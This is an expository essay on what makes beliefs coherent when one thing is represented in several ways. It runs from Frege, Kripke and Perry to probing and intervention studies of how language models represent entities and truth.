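# Coherence of belief in AI systems that represent one thing in several ways

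## How a person can hold opposite beliefs about one thing without contradiction

An artificial neural network, the kind of trained program behind chatbots and game-playing systems, can represent one thing in more than one way. A language model may have one internal state for a person's name and another for her nickname, and it may then answer the same question about her differently depending on which name is used. Such a system might hold two different beliefs without contradiction, but it might also have contradicted itself, failed to retrieve something it had stored, or had no belief on the matter. Telling these possibilities apart requires an account of what makes beliefs coherent, and the existing accounts come from philosophers who were thinking about people.

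Roughly, a person's beliefs are coherent when reasoning alone would not show her that she must give one up. Beliefs can be coherent in this sense even if they cannot all be true. This happens when someone holds opposite beliefs about one thing that she takes to be two things.

### One planet, two names

Ancient stargazers called the brightest star of the evening Hesperus and the brightest star of the morning Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus, so the two names have the same referent (the thing in the world that a word or an internal state stands for). "Hesperus is Hesperus" is a truth of logic that anyone can accept without observing the sky, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" should be equally informative, and they plainly aren't.

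The German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a name must contribute more than the thing it stands for. He called this additional contribution the name's sense, and explained it using the idea of a mode of presentation, the way a thinker has a thing in mind. Someone can have Venus in mind as the light in the west after sunset or as the light in the east before dawn. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are co-referring, which means that they both stand for the same thing, Venus, whether or not the person using them realises it.

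The same puzzle arises about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses the standard example of Lois Lane, treating the Superman stories as fact. Lois believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent, her colleague at the newspaper, is not. Since Clark Kent is Superman, it seems we should be able to swap the names and report that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong. She would then believe a proposition and its negation, yet it seems wrong to call her irrational, because she has made no mistake in reasoning. Philosophers call this a Frege case. Lois has two modes of presentation of one man and does not know that they present the same man.

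### Pierre and the two Londons

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, describes a case in which a person appears to hold contradictory beliefs even though nobody has swapped one name for another in reporting them. Forbidding such swaps in belief reports would therefore not be enough to remove the problem.

Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. From what he hears about a famous distant city, he decides that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an unattractive part of London. His neighbours know no French, so he learns English by talking to them, never by translating. He rarely leaves the district and comes to accept "London is not pretty". He never withdraws his French sentence, because he hasn't realised that Londres is the place where he lives.

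Two seemingly harmless principles turn this story into a puzzle. According to the disquotation principle, if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then she believes that p. French has a principle of the same form. Whether anything similar holds for a language model is a separate question. According to the translation principle, if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is also true in that language.

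Pierre sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie", so by French disquotation the sentence "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. He also sincerely assents to "London is not pretty", so by English disquotation he believes that London is not pretty. These principles therefore imply that Pierre has contradictory beliefs, although he may be an excellent logician.

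Kripke says that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen". Pierre could not work out by reasoning alone that one of his two beliefs must be false. He would have to learn from an outside source, such as a map or a bilingual friend, that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

A stronger version of the principle linking assent to belief produces a contradiction in our own description of Pierre. On this version, a speaker who isn't holding back is disposed to assent to "p" if and only if she believes that p. Pierre has no inclination to assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty. But the French half of the argument has just established that he does. In the teaching notes *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Sider compares these steps with the Lois Lane argument and finds them almost exactly parallel, which was Kripke's point. Since the Pierre argument reaches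 an absurdity without exchanging names, the absurdity in the Lois Lane argument doesn't show that exchanging names is the mistake.

Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*, keeps the step from assent to belief, which he regards as close to true by definition, and rejects the step from lack of assent to lack of belief. His counterexample is Pierre, who does not assent to "London is pretty" in English but does believe it, as his assent in French shows. Salmon reads Kripke as preferring a different solution, that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes London is pretty. Officially, Kripke claimed only that "the puzzle is a puzzle" and that any account of belief has to deal with it.

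The puzzle can also arise within one language. In Kripke's companion case, Peter learns "Paderewski" as the name of a pianist and later hears it used for a Polish statesman. The two are the same man, but Peter thinks poorly of politicians' musical gifts and assumes that the pianist and the statesman are different people. He will say that Paderewski had musical talent and, when thinking of the statesman, that Paderewski had none. Peter has two modes of presentation for one person even though he uses only one name, so we can't work out how many ways someone has of thinking about a thing by counting their words for it.

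### The shopper with the torn sack

Some Frege cases concern the thinker himself. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart.

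A change in belief explains why Perry stopped, and the natural way to state the new belief is "I am making a mess". He argues that no other way of picking himself out can replace "I". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, because he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also be wrong about that, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead.

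Perry then adds mirrors to the story. He sees a reflection of himself pushing a cart, mistakes it for another customer, points, and says truly, "I believe that he is making a mess." His belief is about the right man and correctly describes what that man is doing, but it makes him speed up.

Philosophers call a belief of this sort indexical because expressing it takes a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose referent depends on who uses it, where and when. They call it *de se* if it is about oneself as oneself, and not merely about somebody who happens to be oneself. Perry's other examples involve time and place. A professor who has believed all morning that his meeting starts at noon sits still until he comes to believe that it starts now. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook but disagree about which lake is in front of them. Philosophers dispute whether such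 cases involve a special kind of belief. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever calling the whole topic an illusion, while Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are essential indexicals in his original sense.

Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, and each of them will look in his own cart. But they believe different things, since each belief is about a different person. A person can also believe the same thing through different belief states. Before, during and after the meeting, the professor believes the same thing about noon, that the meeting starts then. But he believes it first as "will begin", then as "is beginning", then as "has begun", and the fitting actions are to prepare,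 then to go, then to apologize. Someone who doesn't notice that his situation has changed can go from true beliefs to false ones without any change in his head. Rip Van Winkle woke after twenty years in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in, so he still thought he was a young man.

### Where to put the difference

Philosophers agree that Lois, Pierre and the shopper are all rational, but disagree about why. Each of them has two of something, and the main theories differ over what that something is.

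Fregeans hold that the two beliefs have different contents. Lois's thoughts about Superman contain one sense, and her thoughts about Clark Kent contain another. So when she believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot, she does not believe and disbelieve the same proposition, and on this view it is not irrational for her to hold both beliefs.

The Fregean account requires a belief report to reflect how the believer thinks of the thing in question, which is a lot to require of ordinary reports. If McKay says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", we can't tell from his "I" how Alice thinks of him, and she certainly doesn't think of him as "I". If someone reports that many people believe McKay will solve it, those people presumably think of him in many different ways, and the speaker needn't know any of them. A Fregean can answer that the believer's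 way of thinking only has to be suitably similar to the speaker's. But nobody has found it easy to say how similar the two must be, if having the same referent isn't enough.

Referentialists take the reports of Lois's beliefs literally. They hold that a name contributes only its referent, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express the same proposition, which has the man himself as a constituent. Lois therefore believes a proposition and its negation, but referentialists deny that this makes her irrational. Borrowing Perry's distinction, they say she believes the proposition by way of one belief state and its negation by way of another. They replace the principle that it is irrational to believe p and not-p at the same time with a weaker one, that it is irrational to believe both at the same time *and in the same way*. They also hold that if Lois refuses to assent to "Clark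 Kent is strong", it follows only that there is some way of taking the proposition in which she does not accept it. She may still accept it in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares inferring that she does not accept it at all to concluding that Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk to school naked.

Referentialists must accept that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true, though almost nobody would say it unprompted. Most reply that the report is true but misleading, because it suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". David Braun, also a referentialist, doubts that ordinary speakers are sophisticated enough to convey that sort of information about how a person believes something.

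The theory of mental files comes closer to describing a mechanism. A mental file is a store of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. François Recanati has developed the idea at book length, and Ball's *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* explains and criticises his version. Each file has its own channel for information about its object, such as seeing it or hearing about it. Pierre has two files on London, one filled from travellers' tales in France and the other from walking about his district. The first contains "pretty" and the second contains "not pretty", and nothing links the two entries.

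A thinker can automatically combine information held in a single file. Anyone who hears "Cicero is bald and he is fat" can conclude that someone is both bald and fat. "Cicero is bald and Tully is fat" is about the same Roman, but drawing that conclusion from it also requires the belief that Cicero is Tully. An identity belief of this kind, that a is b, lets a thinker use for b the information she holds about a. On the file theory, Pierre's beliefs are coherent because he has no identity belief linking his files, and they would become incoherent as soon as he formed one.

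Ball questions how much anyone can learn about the files from outside. He imagines two designs for a computer that records the weather. The first has a "now" store, whose contents the machine copies into a new dated file at each tick of its clock before wiping the store. The second has no such store. It opens a new numbered file at each tick and treats the file with the highest number as being about the present. Both machines can report the current temperature. Ball argues that almost any system can be described either as having special indexical files or as having ordinary files and a rule for selecting one of them, and that it is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two descriptions, even for human beings. Perry's examples do not settle the question, because explaining them requires two distinct files but not two kinds of file.

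The choice among these theories matters less for judging coherence than it seems to, because they all give the same verdict in every case so far. On all of them, the verdicts would change if the person came to accept that a is b.

### Conflict without mistaken identity

That agreement does not extend to people who have made no mistake about identity. The philosopher David Lewis reported in 1982 that he had once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one of these beliefs had to be false, and Lewis, who was not mistaking one street for two, could have found that out by drawing a map.

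Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs would behave. When Lewis is walking along Nassau Street and is asked which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. If asked in either place, he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them. Each habit makes sense given some beliefs, but no single consistent set of beliefs makes sense of them all. Egan argues that dropping the demand for consistency and crediting Lewis with all three beliefs at once does not help. A list of all three beliefs would not be enough to predict which way he points on a given occasion.

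Egan instead recommends fragmentation, the view that one thinker can have several separate bodies of belief, each guiding action in different circumstances. Lewis held a view of this kind, and Robert Stalnaker developed another in the 1980s. Fragmentation also covers cases in which none of the beliefs are false. In one of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, so neither supposing that she was confident of it all along nor supposing that she wasn't can explain both answers. In another example, a friend of Egan's lost his television in a power cut and went upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. He knew that computers run on electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

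Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, formalize this idea with a table. They begin with hackers of the early 1980s, who prized a phone book sorted by number. It had the same listings as the ordinary one, but its order let them look up a name from a number. Memory can also be easier to search in one direction than the other. Their character Jack has a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. He can recall her apartment when given her name, but when given the apartment, he says he knows the answer and can't recall her name. Each row of the table pairs a circumstance with the information Jack has available in it, and the row for "given the name" has an entry that the row for "given the apartment" lacks.

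Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a table with a separate row for every possible question would only list what Jack does, without explaining it. The rows have to be fine enough to capture his behaviour but coarse enough to leave a pattern. Elga and Rayo don't claim that a row corresponds to a component of the brain, which fits their aim of comparing thinkers who are built very differently. They also see their tables as close to Frege's modes of presentation. In their view, a proposition together with a mode of presentation amounts to a proposition together with a circumstance in which the thinker can access it.

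Explaining Lewis's state is different from excusing it. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga replace the rows with credence functions, which express degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1. On their theory, rationality does not require an ordinary person to have worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, but it does require her to be logically competent and often to engage in trains of thought that combine her fragments. Such a train of thought was available to Lewis but not to Pierre.

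### How far apart two credences may be

Most people are unsure whether a is b. Someone who suspects that Clark Kent is Superman should not have very different views of how strong Clark Kent is and how strong Superman is. The probability axioms set an exact limit on how much these views may differ.

Let P(Fa) be her credence that a is F, P(Fb) her credence that b is F, and P(a = b) her credence that a and b are one thing. If a is F and a is b, then b is F. Nobody coherent is more confident of a claim than of something it entails, so

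P(Fa and a = b) ≤ P(Fb).

Now split her credence that a is F into the part where a is b and the part where it isn't:

P(Fa) = P(Fa and a = b) + P(Fa and a ≠ b).

The first part is at most P(Fb), as just shown. The second is at most P(a ≠ b), which is 1 − P(a = b). Therefore P(Fa) − P(Fb) ≤ 1 − P(a = b). The same argument with a and b exchanged gives the limit in the other direction, and the two together give

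|P(Fa) − P(Fb)| ≤ 1 − P(a = b).

The right-hand side is the coherence bound, which is the most the two credences can differ for a given credence in the identity. It follows easily from the axioms and is not a published finding about belief.

Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that a is F and 0.3 that b is F, a difference of 0.6. If her credence that a is b is 0.3, the difference can be at most 0.7, so her credences are coherent. For example, she could assign 0.3 to there being one thing, which is F; 0.6 to there being two things, of which only a is F; and 0.1 to there being two things, neither of them F. This distribution gives all three of her credences. If her credence that a is b is instead 0.95, the difference can be at most 0.05, so no distribution gives all three. To be coherent, she has to bring 0.9 and 0.3 much closer together, lower her credence in the identity to 0.4 or less, or do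 some of each, and the axioms don't determine which.

Pierre gives almost no credence to London's being Londres, so his bound is close to 1 and he can think what he likes of each. Once a map convinces him that they are the same city, the bound drops to nearly 0. The bound doesn't depend on the evidence for the identity, so a man who refuses to believe a well-established identity can stay within it forever. His fault is something other than this kind of incoherence.

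The derivation assumes that "a is F" and "b is F" can have separate credences. A strict referentialist about content denies this. She holds that they express one proposition, which has one credence, and that "a is b" expresses the same proposition as "a is a", which has credence 1. The inequality then reads 0 ≤ 0 and rules nothing out. To make it useful, she has to assign credences to a proposition *as believed in a certain way*, or to the sentences a person accepts.

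The bound also assumes that a person has a single credence function. A fragmented thinker has several, and the bound applies to each separately. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure in every circumstance that a is b. When the conversation is about a, she gives 0.9 to both "a is F" and "b is F". When it is about b, she gives 0.3 to both. Neither fragment breaks the bound. But an experimenter who asked about a on Monday and about b on Tuesday would record 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95 and conclude that she had broken it badly. To find out whether she really had, he would have to ask her both questions in the same circumstance.

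### What to ask of any case

Conflicting answers about a and b, where a and b are the same thing, do not show that a person or a machine has two representations of it. Both names may lead to a single representation, and the answers may differ because the opinion behind them is unsteady. Conversely, Peter had two representations of Paderewski under a single name.

Two representations of one thing can carry different information, as Pierre's did, since one came from hearsay and the other from his own street. They can also carry the same information, like the two phone books, which had the same listings and differed only in what was easy to look up. Jack's trouble with apartment 23-H is like the phone book case, because he has failed to recall a name and holds no second opinion about who lives there.

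If the system does not accept that a is b, it can coherently hold opposite beliefs about a and b. If it does accept this, the bound allows only a small gap between those beliefs, and a large gap means that the system is incoherent or that its beliefs are fragmented. Saying yes to "a is b" is weak evidence of acceptance. Better evidence is that the system learns something new about a and applies it to b without prompting.

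## How to tell what a trained network represents and whether it believes it

Our only evidence of what Pierre believes is what he says and does. With a neural network, researchers can also inspect every number it computes, change any of them and run it again. This lets them test whether two names lead to one representation or two. But the numbers are unlabeled, and it takes some care to show that a pattern among them represents a person, let alone that the network believes something about her.

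### From text to activations

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Attention can move information from "New" into the vector at "Orleans", which can then represent the American city.

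These vectors are the model's activations, the numbers it computes for the present input. Its weights are stored numbers, fixed in training, that determine how each layer transforms those vectors. The prompt doesn't mention Louisiana, so that information has to come from the weights. If the prompt had given an invented character a profession, only the activations would carry that information, and it would be gone when the conversation ended.

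Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it is inactive but could be activated. An occurrent attitude is active at the time, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones.

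When a model answers differently about one person under two names, its weights may hold a single body of information about her, which her full name activates and her nickname doesn't. The model would then have failed to recall something, as Jack did. Or the weights may hold two bodies of information that disagree. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can read a list of beliefs directly from the weights. Researchers mostly infer what the weights hold from the activations that different prompts produce, and they have to decide which prompts count. If a model produces a fact under only one name, whether it has the dispositional belief is as unclear as it was with Lucille and "Gretl".

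Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to explain what AI systems do in terms of propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire and credence, and eventually to log all the important ones as they occur. He argues that this requires more than finding a system's concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system may believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it. By this standard, a researcher who finds two vectors for one person has found at most two concepts, and hasn't yet shown that the system has two beliefs.

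Whether a network has a mind is a separate dispute, which Chalmers mostly avoids by using a broader notion of attitude. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

### Four requirements for something to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it was trained to predict the next word. They say critics who deny this confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict text. The question is then whether a model internally distinguishes true sentences from false ones and uses the distinction to produce its output.

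Researchers look for such a distinction with probes. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that they train to read a piece of information from the model's activations, without access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is considering. They propose four requirements that a representation found this way should meet to be called belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

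Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. But a probe can pass this test without tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that performed well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original data. Many properties correlate with truth, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

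Coherence requires the representation to roughly obey logic or, if it comes in degrees, the probability axioms. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on combinations of the two, such as the sentence that joins them with "and".

Uniformity means that one way of reading the representation works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities should also work on statements about the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this. In their experiments, the direction in activation space that separated true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

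Use means that the model should rely on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by intervention, deliberately changing activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether "Paris is in France" was true, shifted its activations from the supposed "true" direction towards the "false" one, and measured the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". If such shifts systematically make a model's answers less accurate, that is evidence that it was using the representation to tell true from false.

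Frege cases are a problem for the coherence requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein want the measured belief to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score because they describe the same state of affairs. But "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" also describe the same state of affairs, at least according to referentialists. A model in Lois Lane's position, not knowing that Superman is Clark Kent, would give the two sentences different scores and be rated less coherent, although Lois has made no mistake in reasoning. The natural repair, which the coherence bound makes, is to require equal scores only to the extent that the system accepts that the two names refer to the same thing.

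Testing whether a model's beliefs are coherent can also be circular. If coherence is part of what makes a representation count as belief, then incoherent readings may only mean that the probe is measuring something other than belief. To show that a model has incoherent beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent, a researcher therefore first has to show, using other statements, that the probe measures belief.

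Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements. They trained linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and on single attention heads, the units that perform attention. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing activations along the probes' truth directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that held across subjects, which is more encouraging than Marks and Tegmark's result. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose outputs can serve as probabilities, and with cross-dataset probing, in which a probe trained on one collection of statements is tested on another. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard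 accounts of belief, and they found the best evidence in individual attention heads. We can't infer from a moderate score on these tests how a model would do on pairs of sentences that differ only in which name they use for one person.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a far stricter standard, exact coherence, which requires a probe's estimates to satisfy four inequalities at once, within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. No more than 0.206 per cent of the pairs tested passed in any combination of model and subject, and two of the four inequalities accounted for most of the failures. Because the tolerance is so small, near misses fail along with flat contradictions, so the result is compatible with moderate coherence. Few people would probably pass the same test.

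### One representation or two

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has one representation or two for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", the pen name and real name of the same writer. She could start by training a probe to distinguish him from many other writers in sentences that use his pen name, then testing it on sentences that use his real name. If the probe still picks him out, the activations for the two names have something in common.

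The probe may have learned to detect nineteenth-century American humorists in general rather than Twain, so the sentences need to include other writers who fit that description. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this kind of control. The experimenters gave models long sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states and tested whether the activations tracked how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. A probe could recover these probabilities, but perhaps only because the activations contained the model's predictions of the next symbol. So the experimenters compared the probe's performance with what those predictions alone would allow. For one process, called Mess3, no linear probe can distinguish the two kinds of information, and there, as expected, the activations showed nothing beyond the predictions. Only processes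 where a linear probe can distinguish them can provide evidence that the activations track the hidden-state probabilities themselves.

If the probe fails on the second name, the model may still hold the information in a different code. The researcher can check by training a fresh probe on the second name. If the fresh probe succeeds, the information is there in another form.

She could also run the model on a question about Samuel Clemens, but replace the activations at his name with those from the same question about Mark Twain. If the model gave different answers for the two names and now gives its Twain answer, the difference lay in the activations she replaced. If it gave the same answer for both names and still does, the two sets of activations may be interchangeable for this question, or the model may be ignoring them. To rule out the second possibility, she has to put in the activations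 for an unrelated writer and confirm that the answer changes.

Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used an exchange to study how models distinguish what is true in a text from what somebody in it believes. When they took the part of the activations that carried the believed value (a colour, say) and put it where the model was reading the real one, or the reverse, the reading moved most of the way to the imported value. They report 95 per cent of the way in Qwen2.5-14B, 89 per cent in Mistral-7B and 87 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, against a floor of 3 per cent. A separate mechanism selected which value the question called for. So a model can produce two different answers with one kind of store and a rule for choosing what to read, much like the second of Ball's two weather computers.

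Another test is to change the model's information about something under one name and see whether its answers under the other name change too. The change has to be made in the weights or in text that comes before both questions, because altering the activations in one run doesn't affect later runs. For example, a researcher might write in the prompt that Mark Twain owned a parrot called Solomon, then ask what Samuel Clemens called his parrot. The answer "Solomon" suggests that information given under one name is available under the other. But the model might name the only parrot in the prompt whoever the question was about, so she also has to ask about another writer's parrot. If the model can't name Clemens's parrot, she should check that it can name Twain's, because it may have failed to take in the sentence.

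A positive result here is consistent with two mechanisms. The model may use one representation for both names, or it may have two representations connected by a belief that Twain and Clemens were the same man. Either would make the model use what it learns about Twain when answering questions about Clemens. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that says Twain and Clemens were different men might help distinguish the mechanisms. If the transfer stops, that is some evidence for two linked representations, though the model might just be following the prompt.

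Finally, she can ask the model whether Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. A "yes" shows that the model can state the identity, perhaps because the sentence appeared many times in its training data. As a control, she should also ask about pairs of names that belong to different people, since some models will agree to almost anything. She should ask in the same conversation as her other questions, or she may be comparing one fragment with another. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles and asked them which attribute had mattered most. The stated reasons were a limited guide to what drove the choices, and a model's answer about an identity may be an equally limited guide to whether it uses that identity.

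### Information that is present but not used

All of these tests depend on the difference between information that a researcher can find in a model's activations and information that the model uses. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) show how much the two can differ. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in turn. Each character had one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition, and a four-sentence description that implied the trait without naming it. They then tried to read the characters' traits from the activations at the end of each sentence.

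Classifiers could read a character's trait almost perfectly from the model's encoding of the sentences about that character, and a little less reliably from its encoding of the sentences about the next character. The model used a different code in each case. Bogdan and Lindsey call these codes the current-entity slot, which holds the trait of the character being described, and the prior-entity slot, which holds the trait of the character before. The weights of the classifiers for the two slots were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Averaged over all characters and positions, a probe limited to one code was right 29.7 per cent of the time and a probe that could choose between two codes was right 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Someone who tried to read the prior-entity slot with a classifier trained on the current-entity slot could easily have concluded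 that the trait wasn't there.

The codes behave rather like indexicals. The model represents patience as a trait of "this character" and, once the text has moved on, as a trait of "the previous character". Perry's professor similarly changed how he thought of his meeting once it had begun.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model did with the prior-entity slot. In one experiment, the prompt listed six characters and their traits (Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, then Carol, David and Elaine) and asked who came after Alice, which was Bob. In a second version, Alice and Carol swapped places, so the answer was David. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Those two sentences had the same words in both versions, so the important difference was in what the activations carried over from the sentences before. The model's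 preference shifted from Bob towards David. In another experiment, they altered the activations at Bob's trait to represent the previous character as having the opposite trait. The model became more likely to report that two neighbours in the list were opposites.

The same slot mattered little for other questions. When the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the activations at Alice's own sentence changed the answer, but changing those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe could have read Alice's height from them. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. The interventions were probably not too weak, because interventions at those positions did change the answers about order and opposites. Bogdan and Lindsey warn against over-anthropomorphizing but compare the condition to blindsight, in which people respond to things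 they say they cannot see.

Without intervention, the model answers these questions correctly because it can look back at Alice's own sentence. The conflict appears only when someone alters one of the copies. When the experimenters changed the prior-entity slot, they could get the model to report a clash between neighbours, but it still gave the original traits when asked to recite the whole list. The altered model has two conflicting representations of one character's trait, and each guides different answers. Egan would probably recognise this as fragmentation. A representation can therefore meet the use requirement for some questions and fail it for others, so a single successful intervention doesn't establish that a model believes something in the ordinary sense, in which a belief is available for many purposes.

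The limits may not apply to every model. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that seem to require storing two facts at one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that swaps the roles for drinks. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at identifying who prepared or consumed what, and much larger open models regularly made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly on the difficult version, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not look inside those models to see how. They also did not let models reason in writing before answering, which would have allowed a model to restate the sentence in an easier form.

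### Reading off which entity a model represents

A probe can only give answers from a list the researcher chose in advance. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) remove this restriction in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* with the Entity Lens, which turns an activation into a name. They take the vector at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and feed it back into the model as input, along with an extra vector. They train only the extra vector, so that the model writes out the full name.

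Morand and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights. In the best of these, the method recovered up to 65 per cent of names exactly. When the model could also see the original text and copy from it, the best figure was 93 per cent. As a control, they trained the method on random runs of three tokens instead of names, and the figures dropped to 9 and 19 per cent respectively. The models therefore seem to treat names as units rather than just remembering the last few tokens well.

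The vectors also carry information about the thing named. A linear transformation trained on only 50 examples could turn the vector for a landmark into one from which the method produced the right country 74 per cent of the time. Averaging the vectors over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover but the country harder to recover. A researcher comparing two names therefore has to decide whether she wants information about the words or about the things they name.

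The most suggestive result on co-reference is only a single example. When Morand and colleagues applied the lens to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark" in the model Phi-2, the vector at "Lights" produced "City of Lights" in an early layer and "Paris" in later ones. This is striking because they had trained the extra vector to return the words of the text, not another name for the same city. But the model may have been predicting "Paris" as the next word, which needn't mean that it had identified the city all along.

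Their scoring doesn't show how often this happens. If the text contained "NYC" and the lens produced "New York City", they counted it as a failure, which is why they describe their figures as a lower bound. Someone studying different names for the same thing would want to count those failures. Even then, two vectors that both produce "New York City" might differ in the other information they carry.

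### What makes two states be about the same thing

The tests so far compare internal states with each other. They don't establish that two states are both about Mark Twain, or that either is about anything. The experimenter assumes that both are about him when she picks two names that English speakers use for one man. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state about a particular person or thing.

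Externalists say that what a state stands for depends on its history and surroundings as well as on what is inside the system. The best-known version is Kripke's account of names. Someone names a thing, others pick up the name from them, and a later speaker refers to whatever lies at the start of the chain, even if most of what she believes about it is false. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever argue for extending such accounts to AI systems, after removing the parts that apply only to humans. When a language model uses the name "Twain", the chain would run from Twain to people who wrote about him, then to the training text and the weights. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Mandelkern and Linzen also argue on externalist grounds that language models can refer.

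On this view, the vectors for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" co-refer because both chains lead back to one man, even if the vectors don't resemble each other and the model doesn't accept that the two are the same man. The view therefore suits Frege cases well. Resemblance isn't enough for co-reference either, since two villages with nearly identical descriptions could have nearly identical vectors. But Kripke's chains connect uses of words, and a vector in a middle layer is not a word. The vector at "Lights" may carry information about the city, the phrase and the rest of the sentence. An externalist has to say which part of the vector inherits the name's reference, and will probably have to look at how the model uses the vector to do so.

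Internalists determine what a state represents by its role among the system's other states. Piantadosi and Hill, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite as the opposing view, use conceptual roles to dismiss the worry that language models have no contact with the things their words are about. If meaning is only role, the vectors for Twain and Clemens differ in meaning to the extent that they support different inferences in the model. But a strictly internal account can't establish that both are about the same man. In a world where Superman and Clark Kent were two people, a copy of Lois Lane could have states with all the same internal roles, and she would be right to treat them as two people.

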